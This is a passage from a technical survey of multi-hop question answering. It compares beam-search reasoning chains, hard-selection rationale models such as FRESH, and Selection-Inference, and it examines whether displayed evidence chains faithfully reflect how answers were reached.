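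The opposite can also happen. In the earlier failure case, where the extractor jumps to a sentence because of the name "South Korean", the top chain contains the answer but doesn't justify it. The second chain is a distractor, the others include more distractors, and the correct chain ranks fifth. A beam of four might have missed it. Cutting the merged text to five sentences could also remove part of it, since its sentences are added last. Even if they all reached the answer model, the model could still have copied the answer from the top chain. The fifth chain is the one people would find convincing, but that doesn't show that the model used it to reach the answer.

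### Letting the answer model choose a path

Asai, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Retrieve Reasoning Paths over Wikipedia Graph for Question Answering*, also keep several chains, but their answer model takes the answer from only one. Their chains, which they call reasoning paths, consist of paragraphs. For HotpotQA, they search about 5.2 million opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, connected by 23.4 million links.

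The search starts from up to 500 paragraphs that share words with the question. BERT encodes the question together with each candidate, and a recurrent network, whose state depends on the paragraphs picked so far, gives each candidate a probability. After each pick, the new candidates are the paragraphs the picked one links to, the best candidate left over from the previous step, and an end-of-evidence symbol. The path ends when the network picks this symbol, so paths can have different lengths. The probabilities don't have to add up to 1, so two good continuations can both score highly, whereas in Chen and colleagues' extractor they would have to share the probability.

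A path's score is the product of its probabilities, and the search keeps the best eight paths. The answer model, a larger BERT, reads the question together with all the paragraphs of each path, one path at a time, and estimates the probability that the path contains the answer. The system then ignores the retriever's scores and extracts the answer from the path the answer model rates highest.

To see what each part contributes, Asai and colleagues removed parts of the system and tested it again with 100 starting paragraphs:

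| Version | Answer exact match |
|---|---|
| Full system | 59.5 |
| Beam search, answer taken from the retriever's top path | 57.4 |
| Greedy search | 56.2 |
| Each paragraph scored independently of earlier picks | 42.1 |

Searching more widely adds 1.2 points here, and letting the answer model choose among the paths adds another 2.1. Asai and colleagues attribute the second gain to how much text each model reads at once. The retriever encodes each paragraph separately, while the answer model can compare a path's paragraphs word by word. In one of their examples, the correct path, from a football club's 2017–18 season to the EFL Cup, was among the eight paths, but the retriever ranked a different one higher.

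The last row of the table is much stronger evidence for picking in sequence than Chen and colleagues' gaps of under two points. When the search covers all of Wikipedia instead of ten paragraphs, a paragraph that shares few words with the question is very hard to find without knowing what came before it in the chain.

The answer model also tends to rank longer paths highest. Its top-ranked paths average 2.21 paragraphs, compared with 1.96 for the retriever, although every question in HotpotQA has exactly two annotated paragraphs. The difference could arise because multiplying probabilities lowers the retriever's scores for longer paths, but the retriever may instead have learned that paths usually contain two paragraphs.

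Sometimes the answer model chooses a single paragraph. One question asks for the other, occasional occupation of the Australian actress and producer who stars in "Before I Go to Sleep". The paragraph on Nicole Kidman calls her an "Australian actress, producer and occasional singer", which matches the question closely enough to answer it without the paragraph on the film. Asai and colleagues suggest that their method can detect questions that need only one hop. They may be right about this question, but many of the single-paragraph paths are probably incomplete. The system's exact match was only 31.2 on the 403 questions for which it chose one paragraph, compared with 60.0 for paths of two paragraphs and 63.0 for paths of three.

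The chosen path is a better explanation than the top chain of a merged set because it includes all the text from which the answer model extracted its answer. But the model may not have used every paragraph in the path, and its choice also depended on its readings of the other seven paths.

Asai and colleagues explain in their appendix that the system selects the supporting sentences it displays only after the path and the answer are final. A separate copy of the retriever, with its own parameters, reads each sentence of the path together with the question and the answer. It receives the correct answer during training and the system's predicted answer at test time. Asai and colleagues note that this step can't affect the accuracy of the answers. For the same reason, the selected sentences are a justification found afterwards and can't be a record of how the system reached its answer. If the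 answer is wrong, the selector looks for sentences that fit the wrong answer. The system's supporting-fact F1 of 76.1, well above that of most earlier systems, measures how well the selector chooses these sentences.

### Scoring the whole sequence at once

*End-to-End Beam Retrieval for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents Beam Retrieval, which selects passages from a small set, such as the 20 that come with each MuSiQue question. At each hop, a network takes the question, the passages picked so far and one candidate, and gives the whole sequence a single relevance score. This score replaces the previous one instead of being multiplied by it, so adding a useful passage can raise the score.

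With a beam of two, the retriever scores the 20 passages and keeps the best two. It then pairs each of these with the 19 others, scores the 38 sequences, and again keeps the best two. It stops when the highest score falls below −1 and returns the best sequence from the previous hop. The scores can be negative because they are raw network outputs. When Zhang and colleagues forced the retriever to add one passage too many, the best score averaged between −2.4 and −3.3, depending on the beam size and the number of hops, which is well below the threshold.

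They trained versions with beam sizes of one to four on MuSiQue. Exact match here means the retriever returned exactly the right passages, in any order.

| Beam | Exact match | Training speed | Training memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.18 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 75.47 | 58% | 119% |
| 3 | 74.56 | 42% | 150% |
| 4 | 74.43 | 36% | 194% |

A beam of two scores best, but only by about a point, and another round of training might change the ranking. With a larger network, adding a second chain raised the score by nearly two points, from 77.37 to 79.31. On HotpotQA, where each question has only ten passages, it raised the score by 0.2 points.

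Most of this gain comes from using the beam in training, where every extra chain gives the network more wrong sequences to reject. A retriever trained with a beam of two but restricted to a beam of one at test time still reached 75.13, compared with 74.18 for one that used a beam of one throughout. Keeping a second chain at test time added only another 0.34 points. Zhang and colleagues think wider beams do worse because the wrong sequences eventually far outnumber the right one, which makes the task harder to learn.

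*Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* reports a similar result. For the retriever trained only on correct chains, widening the beam from one to four raised the share of MuSiQue questions with all the needed passages in the top five from 44.6% to 46.3%. A second retriever, trained on both correct chains and chains containing its own mistakes, reached 50.5% with a beam of one and 50.7% with a beam of four. Keeping spare chains seems to matter much less once a retriever can recover from a mistake. Hu and Ji's retriever did worse when it learned from its own picks, but half of the training cases here still had correct histories.

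Ranking the chains is often harder than finding them. Zhang and colleagues took 100 chains per HotpotQA question from an older retriever that searches all of Wikipedia. Its top chain consisted of the two correct passages for 65.9% of the questions, but both passages appeared somewhere among the 100 chains for 85.6%. Reranking the passages with Beam Retrieval raised the 65.9% figure to 82.2%.

The order of passages in what Zhang and colleagues call a chain means very little. They shuffle the earlier passages during training so that the network can handle any order, and their scoring ignores order. The output shows which passages the retriever treats as relevant together, but it is poor evidence that the system reasoned from one to the next.

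### Weighing finished chains

*SupportChain* (Gu, 2026) completes several chains and then weighs their answers, whereas beam search discards chains while it is still building them. A 9-billion-parameter language model splits the question into sub-questions. For each sub-question, it retrieves eight passages, quotes a sentence, and gives a short answer. The model then reads five of the passages, together with these answers, and answers the original question. The full method runs this process three times, each with different examples of how to split a question. A fourth run skips the chain and answers directly from the top five passages.

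A simple statistical model (a logistic regression) then estimates each chain's reliability, r, which is the probability that its answer is right. It uses 16 features of the run, such as whether every sub-question got an answer, whether the last of these matches the final answer, and whether the quotes occur word for word in the passages. The run without a chain gets a fixed reliability equal to its success rate on training questions, which is 0.46 on MuSiQue. The support for an answer a combines the reliabilities of all the runs e that gave it:

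S(a) = 1 − Πₑ (1 − r(e))

If two runs, each with a reliability of 0.3, agree on an answer, its support is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. A single run with a reliability of 0.8 that gives a different answer outweighs them, although it would lose a majority vote.

On MuSiQue this method reached an answer F1 of 63.0, compared with 59.8 for a single chain and 59.6 for a majority vote over the same four runs. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because Gu's voting rule often returns the wording of the run without a chain. When Gu left that run out, the gap fell from 3.4 points to 1.7. The answer from the run estimated to be most reliable scored 62.7 on its own, so most of the benefit comes from estimating which run to trust.

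Those estimates depend very little on the quotes. Removing all the quote features left the F1 on MuSiQue practically unchanged, while removing the features for completeness and agreement lowered it by 1.7 points. Between 95% and 99% of the quotes are word for word, so checking them rarely distinguishes a good chain from a bad one. For the question of where Mary's betrothed was born, the expected answer is Nazareth. All three chains correctly name Joseph but then answer "Fairview, Kentucky", with an accurate quote about Jefferson Davis's birthplace. Each chain has a reliability of only 0.34, but together they give the answer a support of 0.71.

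The formula treats the runs as independent, but they clearly aren't, because the same model makes the same mistake three times. Gu acknowledges that the combined support overstates the chance that the answer is right. In another case, one chain correctly dates the Republican takeover of the US Senate to January 2015, when the new Congress began. That chain has the highest reliability of the four runs (0.82), but the other three give the election year, 2014, and their wrong answer wins with a support of 0.98.

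High support doesn't guarantee that the chains agree. One question identifies a leader by the date of a visit to Ukraine and asks whom that leader met. Two chains give the correct answer, "Pope John Paul II", and a third gives "Soviet President Gorbachev". The run without a chain produces a long text that mentions both men. Gu's method groups answers by matching words, so this text links all four runs into one group. The system returns the right answer with a support of 0.99, but part of that support comes from the chain that led to Gorbachev, so no single chain accurately explains the score.

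### What the scores measure

A beam score is an estimate of relevance, and it can be high for text that doesn't answer the question. Rajesh and colleagues give the example of a question about when the mother of Lothair II, a medieval king, died. One of the system's chains starts from the wrong woman, Ermengarde of Hesbaye, and continues with a stored pair that gives the place of her death, Angers. The system scores this pair at 0.93 because "Where did she die?" closely resembles "When did she die?". The correct pair, which gives the right woman's date of death, scores 0.94. The search still ranks the correct chain first, mainly because its first hop scored higher (0.92 against 0.78).

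Asai and colleagues' ranking estimates whether a path contains the answer, and Gu's reliability estimates whether a run got it right, so both are more closely related to the answer. But neither estimates whether the answer would have been different without the chain. If a model recalled "Chief of Protocol" from its training and was given a perfect chain about Temple, all of these scores would be high even if it didn't use the chain.

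Merging the chains makes it harder to tell which sentences the answer model used. Suppose the beam for the Corliss Archer question contains one chain that goes through the film and another that goes through the sequel, and both end with the sentence about Temple's government posts. The answer model reads all of these sentences together. If deleting the sentence about the film doesn't change the answer, the model may never have used that sentence, or it may have used it and relied on the sentence about the sequel only after the deletion.

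## Making the answer model depend on the chain

A chain with a high score may still have no influence on the answer. One remedy is to give the answer model only the question and the chain. Researchers call this hard selection, because each piece of text either reaches the answer model or doesn't. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, call such systems "inherently faithful", which is a common view. However, hard selection guarantees only that the answer model reads no other text, which is less than that phrase suggests.

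### What hard selection guarantees

Let q be the question, x the text, S the extractor and A the answer model. The system's answer is then

answer = A(q, S(q, x))

If the extractor selects the same sentences from two texts, the answer model receives the same input and gives the same answer, apart from any randomness in its output. Unselected text can therefore affect the answer only by changing which sentences the extractor selects.

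Suppose the extractor selects the three Temple sentences in the Corliss Archer example. Rewriting the paragraph about Janet Waldo would not change the answer as long as the extractor still selected those three sentences. But the new wording might lead the extractor to select a different chain and so change the answer, even if the answer model never received any of the Waldo paragraph. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, describe the guarantee as meaning that unselected input contributes nothing to the prediction. That is true of the answer model but not of the whole system.

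The guarantee also holds only if the extractor passes the answer model words rather than its internal vectors. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* that BERT's vector for one word can contain information from every other word in the input. If an extractor passed on its vector for sentence 3, which refers to Temple only as "she", that vector could also encode her name from sentence 2.

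### FRESH: training the two models separately

Hard selection comes from text classification, where the output is a label such as "positive". Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, train a selector to extract a few words from a text and a predictor to assign the label from those words alone. The words must be enough for the predictor to reach nearly the same result as it would from the full text. The two networks learn together from the labels, without anyone marking the right words in advance, through a form of reinforcement learning that tries out selections and favours those that lead to good predictions.

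Training them together is erratic. When Jain and colleagues ran this method from five random starting points on sentences from film reviews, its F1 ranged from 0.49 to 0.83. They propose a simpler system, FRESH, which never trains the selector and the predictor together:

1. Train a first classifier on the full texts.
2. Use its attention weights or gradients to score how important each word is to it.
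3. Keep the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring continuous stretch, up to a fixed share of the text.
4. Train a second classifier that receives only these extracts, and use its predictions as the system's output.

FRESH uses the importance scores only to choose the extract, and its guarantee of faithfulness applies to the second classifier, so the scores don't have to explain the first classifier faithfully.

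The table gives the F1 of the better variant of each method. The percentages are the share of the text that the predictor receives.

| Task | Full text | Joint training (Lei and colleagues) | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences (20%) | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Topic of news articles (20%) | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Findings of clinical trials (10%) | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Sentiment of whole film reviews (30%) | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
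| MultiRC, whether a proposed answer is true (20%) | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

MultiRC is the closest of these tasks to multi-hop question answering, and FRESH loses only a point on it. But Jain and colleagues also asked people to judge the proposed answers from the extracts. People were right 69% of the time with FRESH's continuous extracts, compared with 65% with random stretches of text and 87% with passages marked by annotators. Each figure is based on 100 examples, so the gap between 69% and 65% means little. The extracts seem to leave out much of the evidence a person would need, though the classifier does almost as well without it. So a good score from the extract alone is weak evidence that the extract justifies the answer.

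*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for systems that display their evidence, calls a system a "pipeline" if its two stages are trained independently and share no parameters. Chen and colleagues' extractor is similar, since it learns from oracle chains without any signal from the answer model. Separate training prevents the two models from adapting to each other, but the extractor can still determine the answer. In FRESH, for example, the importance scores come from a classifier that has processed the whole text and made its own prediction. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't readily explain why it selected a particular extract or how the second classifier uses it.

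### Making each sentence solve the task alone

Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, use one BERT model both to select the evidence and to predict the answer. They pair the question with each sentence separately, and the model scores every possible label for each pair. The highest of these scores counts as the model's confidence in that sentence. The system displays the sentence with the highest confidence and returns its highest-scoring label. One extra candidate is the question with no sentence, in case the model needs no evidence.

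In training, sentence i has a confidence cᵢ and a loss lᵢ, which is low if the model gets the right label from that sentence. The confidences become weights that add up to 1, and training minimises the weighted loss:

wᵢ = exp(cᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ / τ)

total loss = Σᵢ wᵢ lᵢ

The constant τ controls how evenly the weights are spread. Suppose one sentence has a loss of 0.1 and another 2.3. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the total loss is 0.32. With the weights swapped, it is 2.08. The model therefore learns to be confident about the sentences that let it answer correctly, without anyone having to label them.

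This gives a stronger guarantee than ordinary hard selection. The model scores each sentence without reading the others, so deleting any unselected sentence changes neither the answer nor the displayed sentence. An extractor that reads all the paragraphs lacks this guarantee, because one sentence can cause it to select another.

On FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia, the method was 90.1% accurate, compared with 90.2% for a BERT model that read the whole document. On MultiRC, the figures were 66.8% and 67.7%. The method failed on whole film reviews, with 60.6% compared with 90.1%, because reviewers usually mention both good and bad points and no single sentence is enough to determine the verdict.

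The MultiRC result is odd because every question in the dataset is supposed to need several sentences. Glockner and colleagues trained three single-sentence models and found that all three were right on 2,314 of the 4,848 test examples. Ordinary BERT models had an F1 of 93.3 on those examples, but only 11.8 on the 641 that none of the single-sentence models got right. Some of this pattern is luck and shared bias, since the only labels are true and false. Still, it suggests that the ordinary models were mostly not combining sentences either. When Glockner and colleagues let their model choose pairs of sentences, it chose a pair in at most 1.3% of cases unless they trained it on human annotations.

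Even here, the displayed sentence may not have decided the answer. On a version of FEVER in which a claim's wording no longer hints at its label, the model's F1 was only 65.1. Apparently, the model had been relying on the claim's wording much of the time while displaying a relevant sentence from the document. The fact that it rarely chose the candidate without a sentence therefore may not mean that it needed the evidence.

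The drawback of the stronger guarantee is that the model can't connect sentences it reads separately. In the Corliss Archer example, it would have to judge sentence 3 without knowing who "she" is. Glockner and colleagues name this as a limitation, along with the memory needed to process combinations of sentences.

### How a selection can encode the answer

In an ordinary system with a separate selector, the selector can encode the answer in what it selects. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. A classifier is trained on full reviews. A selector then runs this classifier and selects the first word of the review if the result is positive, or the first two words if it is negative. The predictor can recover the result by counting the words it receives. The system is as accurate as the original classifier and satisfies hard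 selection, but the selected words do not explain the result.

Zheng and colleagues then show how to disguise the trick. The selector can instead pick the three most positive or most negative words, depending on the hidden classifier's prediction. A new network can learn to imitate the classifier and selector together, and the result looks like any other system with hard selection.

A system can learn such a code without anyone designing it. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained a selector and a predictor together to recognise handwritten digits. The predictor received only one pixel of each image but was right 96% of the time. One pixel doesn't contain enough information to identify a digit, but the selector had recognised the digit from the whole image and used the pixel's position to pass on the result. Jethani and colleagues prove that the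 optimal solution never selects more than one feature under three common conditions: the label depends only on the input, there are no more labels than input features, and training penalises larger selections.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, call this a Trojan explanation. To look for one, they recorded each selection as a mask, a row of ones and zeros showing which words the selector had kept. They then trained a separate network to predict the system's decision from the mask alone.

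| Task | Chance | Joint training (Lei and colleagues) | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 50.0% | 69.1% | 54.2% |
| Film-review sentences | 50.0% | 59.7% | 52.2% |
| News topics | 25.0% | 41.4% | 35.4% |
| Findings of clinical trials | 33.3% | 33.5% | 38.9% |

On three of the four tasks, FRESH's masks reveal less about the answer than those of the jointly trained system, as one would expect if joint training encourages codes. On the clinical trials they reveal more, so separate training doesn't guarantee that the masks are free of codes. A predictor trained on finished selections can still learn any code that happens to be in them.

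The figures show that information is available in the masks, but Jacovi and Goldberg do not conclude that the predictors used it. The information may also be there without the selector encoding the answer. If reviewers who dislike a film tend to give their verdict in the last line, a selector that simply picks out the verdict will select late words more often in negative reviews. A second test makes text length and punctuation a less likely explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg tried to predict decisions on IMDB using only the length of the text and counts of capital letters and punctuation marks. They were right 51.2% of the time with full reviews, 57.8% with the extracts of the jointly trained system, and 52.5% with FRESH's extracts.

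Liu and colleagues show how readily a predictor learns accidental patterns. They trained a selector to keep 10% of each beer review regardless of the label, then trained a predictor on these fragments, which reached about 95% accuracy. A model trained on full reviews was only about 58% accurate on the same fragments, so they contained little real evidence. The predictor did much worse on new reviews, which suggests that it had largely memorised the training examples. But in joint training, the selector can respond to the patterns the predictor has learned and make them more regular. In one of their examples, the selected evidence for a positive review is a full stop.

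Jointly trained selectors can still learn to select the right text. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) tests them on reviews in which the grammatical articles give away the label, so the right selection is known. All but one of the models selected the articles almost perfectly. The exception mostly selected the first few words, yet its accuracy was still above 97%. Training generally leads to the right selection when the cue is this obvious, but real questions rarely contain such a cue.

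### Deciding on one sentence and passing on another

A selector can mislead without using any code. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a reviewer who found a film about the history of Iran interesting but was disappointed that it was short. The selector treats the word "Iran" as a sign of a negative review. Its training examples come from people, who wouldn't cite that word as a reason, so it passes "disappointed" to the predictor instead. The predictor gives a negative label for what looks like a sensible reason. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the result, but nobody could tell this from the selected word.

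The example is invented, but extractors of reasoning chains do have this incentive. They learn what a good chain looks like from oracle chains and annotated supporting facts, and they may output sentences in a different order from the one in which they found them. An extractor could find sentence 3 by searching for a government post, then put the sentence about the film before it because chains in the training data usually begin that way.

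Zheng and colleagues tested how predictable selectors are by replacing single words in film-review sentences with words of similar meaning, considering only replacements that left the system's prediction unchanged. One system changed its selection after 33.5% of these replacements and another after 22.6%. In the first system, over 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one. Graduate students who knew machine learning then tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, when guessing would give about 40. These results show that people who see the selected words may still have little idea why the system selected them, but don't prove that the selectors had decided the answer in advance.

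### From labels to answers copied from the text

All these tests concern classification, mostly of whole reviews or short sentences. In the simplest kind of code, the position of a selected sentence stands for a label such as "negative". This can't work when the answer model has to copy the answer from its input, as it usually does in HotpotQA, where most answers are stretches of text. The chain must then contain the answer itself, such as "Chief of Protocol", which is normally in the last sentence.

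Yes-or-no questions are the exception, because an extractor could select one sentence for "yes" and two for "no", and an answer model trained on its output could learn the rule. The same could happen with multiple-choice questions such as WikiHop's if the answer model chooses from a list, because there are usually enough sentences to assign a different one to every option.

For answers copied from the text, a more likely problem is that the chain acts as a weak code, which greatly narrows down the answer without identifying it. Oracle chains end with a sentence that contains the answer, so an answer model trained on them can learn to look there for a phrase of the right type. In the Corliss Archer chain, sentence 3 contains only two government posts, so the model has only two options to choose from.

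The extractor could even leave out the first hop without losing accuracy. Jethani and colleagues also prove that, when larger selections carry a penalty, the optimal selector omits features that matter only because they determine which other features are relevant. In their medical example, a blood test for heart injury determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is the better guide to a patient's risk. The selector can read the blood test and select only the more useful image. The sentence about "Kiss and Tell" has the same role as the blood test, because its main use is to show which person's career to look up. An extractor could read that sentence, select only sentence 3 and still get the right answer, but the chain would then show only one of the two hops it used.

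Training an extractor on oracle chains encourages this less than training it for accuracy, because the loss depends on matching the oracle. But two concerns still apply in full: the extractor may base its decision on one sentence and pass a different one to the answer model, and the answer model may read only the last sentence.

Jethani and colleagues' remedy for codes could be adapted to chains. They evaluate selections with a separate predictor trained on randomly chosen parts of the input, so it cannot have learned what a particular selector's choices mean. For question answering, the predictor would be an answer model trained on random sets of sentences in random order. If it did much worse on the extractor's chains than the system's own answer model, the difference might come from a convention between the extractor and the system's model rather than from the evidence. Passing this test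 would show that a chain contains useful text, but the extractor could still have chosen it for hidden reasons.

### Answering first and selecting afterwards

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) proposes making the selector's hidden decision explicit. The selector predicts the label and uses that prediction to choose words, while an adversary tries to predict the label from the words left out. If the adversary succeeds, the selection has missed something useful. Zheng and colleagues object that a selector could defeat the adversary by selecting all the relevant words and still include a coded signal, which would be the only part the predictor used. The longer selection would make the code harder to notice.

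Jacovi and Goldberg go further with a scheme they call predict-select-verify. The model first answers from the whole text. A selector then looks for an extract, and the same model reads the extract alone to check that the answer stays the same. The selector can't influence the answer because it comes first. Codes between the two models would also serve no purpose, and accuracy doesn't suffer.

They also use the scheme to compare answers. Their model labelled a news story about a fault in Siemens mobile phones as science and technology, when the correct label was business. The model chose business when it was given only the body of the story, but adding any one of three fragments of the headline ("Siemens", "Cell" or "Users") switched the label back to science and technology. A developer can therefore trace the error to the headline, whether or not the extract looks like a good reason for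 the label.

The drawback is that the answer no longer depends on the extract. For the Corliss Archer question, the model would answer from all ten paragraphs, and the selector would then search for sentences from which the model still answered "Chief of Protocol". Sentence 3 alone might pass, and so might all three Temple sentences. A model that had learned the answer in training might pass with no sentences. Each result would show what input is enough for the model to produce the answer, but not what the model used when it read all ten paragraphs. Jacovi and Goldberg accept this and claim only that the extract supports the decision.

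The brute-force search for the shortest suitable extract can also be slow. A 40-sentence text has 10,700 sets of one to three sentences, and each set needs its own run of the model. Zheng and colleagues add that a model may behave arbitrarily on fragments unlike the texts it was trained on. Jacovi and Goldberg try to prevent this by including random fragments in the training data. Zheng and colleagues would still prefer evidence to be selected before the decision, by a selector that people can understand, but no system described so far has such a selector.

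### Selection-Inference: hiding the question

*Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) also selects sentences before answering, but restricts the next step more severely. The model that draws a conclusion from the selected sentences doesn't receive the question, so it can't work out the answer from the question and then write a conclusion to match.

One of their examples asks what would most effectively reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. The context says that a runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes, that airports have runways, and that congestion usually decreases as the number of pathways increases. The system works in rounds:

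1. A selection model reads the question and the context and outputs the labels of the sentences it wants, such as "sent 0" and "sent 1". A program replaces the labels with the sentences themselves.
2. An inference model reads only those sentences and writes what follows from them. Here it writes that an airport runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes. The system adds this conclusion to the context.
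3. A third model, the halter, reads the question and the new conclusion and judges whether they are enough for an answer. If not, another round begins.

In the second round, the selection model pairs the new conclusion with the sentence about congestion, and the inference model infers that more runways at an airport usually mean less congestion. The halter then receives this conclusion and the list of possible answers, but not the question, and picks the closest match, which is "increasing the number of runways". If the halter doesn't find a conclusion sufficient within a set number of rounds, the system replies "Unknown".

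Using labels prevents the selection model from inventing evidence. Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022) built an earlier version of the system, *Selection-Inference*, and found that a language model often made up facts when it was free to write out its own selection, so they had the model score the existing sentences and took the most probable one. That version learned from five examples in its prompt, ran for a fixed number of rounds and took the last conclusion as its answer. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 58.75% on ten reasoning tasks, compared with 41.32% when the same model wrote out its reasoning in one go before answering.

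The benefit for a reader is clearest when the evidence is ambiguous. In one of their puzzles, the system must guess the colour of a lion called Greg from the colours of other animals. It selects the facts that Brian is a lion and that Brian is white, then concludes that lions are often white and that Greg is therefore white. If the text also mentioned a green lion, a reader could tell from the selected facts which animal the conclusion came from.

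Creswell and Shanahan call a system "faithful" if its computations mirror the definition of a valid argument. Every sentence in a chain must come from the context or from an earlier conclusion, and every conclusion must follow from the sentences selected for it. The labels enforce the first requirement, apart from formatting errors in about 1% of cases. The second is met only if the inference model reasons correctly. Their definition is therefore closer to validity than to what Jacovi and Goldberg call faithfulness, although the restrictions on what each model reads are relevant to faithfulness.

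### Searching over chains of conclusions

The selection model can choose different sentences on different attempts, so the same question can lead to many chains. The 2022 system explores these chains with beam search. A fourth language model, the value function, ranks the partial chains by the probability it assigns to the word "correct" given the context, the question and the chain so far.

Creswell and Shanahan trained the value function on correct steps from annotated proofs and on incorrect steps made by replacing a needed sentence with a random one. All four models are 7-billion-parameter versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. Training does not reward the system for its final answer, which removes one incentive for the private codes of jointly trained systems. However, it requires step-by-step proofs, which few datasets have.

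They measured the effect of search on ProofWriter, a dataset of artificial rules and facts. A typical problem contains the rule that anything blue sees the rabbit, along with facts about several animals. The task is to decide whether a further statement is true.

| Steps needed | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.3% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 94.1% | 98.1% |
| 3 | 82.4% | 92.0% |
| 5 | 38.4% | 63.4% |

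Search matters most on the longest problems, which give the system more chances to select a wrong sentence. On five-step problems without search, splitting the reasoning into restricted steps was less accurate than having a model of the same size write the entire proof in one go and pass it to a halter (38.4% against 44.6%). With search, it was more accurate (63.4% against 56.8%).

On school science questions with distracting sentences in the context, the model that wrote whole proofs remained slightly more accurate (76.2% against 72.9%) even when both systems used search. But it made up facts in 40% of the problems, while the Selection-Inference system never did. For someone who wants to check the evidence, avoiding made-up facts is probably worth losing three points of accuracy.

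### Tests with the wrong context

To test whether answers depended on the context, Creswell and Shanahan gave the systems science questions with sentences from a different question. For ProofWriter, they kept the rules but removed the facts, which makes a valid proof impossible. Both comparison systems write a proof and then an answer. One is EntailmentWriter, an existing system that Creswell and Shanahan extended to produce answers. None of the systems used search in this test.

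| System | Science, right context | Science, wrong context | ProofWriter, full context | ProofWriter, rules only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-Inference | 72.4% | 9.4% | 78.3% | 29.5% |
| Proof, then answer | 64.6% | 30.0% | 65.4% | 61.2% |
| EntailmentWriter, then answer | 50.0% | 23.0% | 53.5% | 53.4% |

Creswell and Shanahan conclude that their system relies on its reasoning and that the other two take shortcuts. The ProofWriter results are strong evidence for the claim about the other two. Removing every fact lowered the score of one by about four points and the score of the other by almost nothing, so their answers can't have depended much on their written proofs.

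The science results are harder to interpret. These questions usually have four options, so guessing would get about 25% right. The comparison systems scored 30.0% and 23.0% with the wrong context, so they may have been guessing rather than recalling anything from training. Selection-Inference scored well below chance, presumably because it could reply "Unknown" and the others had to choose. Declining to answer from irrelevant text is valuable, but a system could do this without using its chains properly when the text is relevant.

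On ProofWriter with the facts removed, the system replied "Unknown" to 69.7% of the questions and answered the other 30.3%. Since 29.5% of all its replies were correct, it must have been right on about 97% of the questions it answered, whereas guessing between true and false would give 50%. The rules therefore contained clues to the answers. Creswell and Shanahan warn that this can happen and suggest that the first comparison system looks for a rule whose conclusion matches the question. Their own system may sometimes do the same. The selection model reads the question and could choose a matching rule, and the inference model could then assert the rule's conclusion without checking its conditions. The final answer would depend on the written chain, but the chain would be invalid and the question would have determined its result.

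### Where the question still has an influence

Hiding the question from the inference model closes only one of several routes by which it can shape the answer.

| Step | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Selection | Question, context and earlier conclusions |
| Inference | Selected sentences only |
| Ranking chains during search | Question, context and the chain so far |
| Deciding whether to stop | Question and latest conclusion |
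| Giving the answer, science questions | Latest conclusion and the options |
| Giving the answer, ProofWriter | Latest conclusion and the question |

The selection model could have learned the right answer to a science question in training and choose sentences that lead the inference model there. The value function could favour chains that head towards an answer it learned in training, and the halter could keep rejecting conclusions until a suitable one appears. In all three cases the answer would still come from the last conclusion, as the design requires, but parametric knowledge would determine that conclusion. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to selectors that decide the answer in advance still applies, although the decision now has to pass through a written conclusion that people can check.

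On ProofWriter, even the final step includes the question. Creswell and Shanahan argue that this is harmless because the dataset has a matching negative for every statement, so the question alone would give only 50% accuracy. Their argument applies to a halter that works from the question alone, but not to a selection model that reads the question together with revealing rules.

In the Corliss Archer example, the system could follow both hops by combining sentences 1 and 2 into a conclusion about Temple, then combining that conclusion with sentence 3. It could also start with sentence 3, conclude that a certain woman was Chief of Protocol, and stop there if the halter classified this as enough to answer the question. Only the halter, and the value function if the system uses search, could prevent this shortcut. Creswell and Shanahan did not test the system on HotpotQA or any other dataset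 where it has to find its own context, so how often this would happen is unknown.

Each call to a language model also remains opaque. A reader can check whether a conclusion follows from the selected sentences, but not how the model reached it or why it selected those sentences. The inference model was almost perfect on ProofWriter when it received the right sentences. On the science questions, an automatic comparison with the reference conclusions accepted only 64% of its conclusions, though some of the rest were probably correct but worded differently. Where a conclusion didn't follow from the selected sentences, the model must have added something of its own, which the chain doesn't show.

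## Comparing chains with human judgement

People can check whether the sentences of a chain support the answer even when they can't tell how the model used them. Researchers do this in three main ways. They compare the chain with sentences that annotators marked, have people answer the question from the chain and rate their confidence, or ask people whether the answer follows from the chain.

### Overlap with marked sentences

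Yang and colleagues proposed comparing a model's selection with HotpotQA's supporting facts as a test of explainability, and supporting-fact F1 became the usual score. One of their examples concerns a musician in the band Mother Love Bone who died shortly before its album "Apple" came out, and asks for that musician's former band. The answer is Malfunkshun, and the crowd workers marked five sentences from two paragraphs:

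1. "Return to Olympus" is the only album by the rock band Malfunkshun.
2. It came out after the band had broken up and its lead singer, Andrew Wood (later of Mother Love Bone), had died.
3. Mother Love Bone was a rock band that formed in Seattle in 1987.
4. Its frontman, Andrew Wood, helped to bring the group to the top of the Seattle music scene.
5. Wood died only days before the planned release of the band's first album, "Apple".

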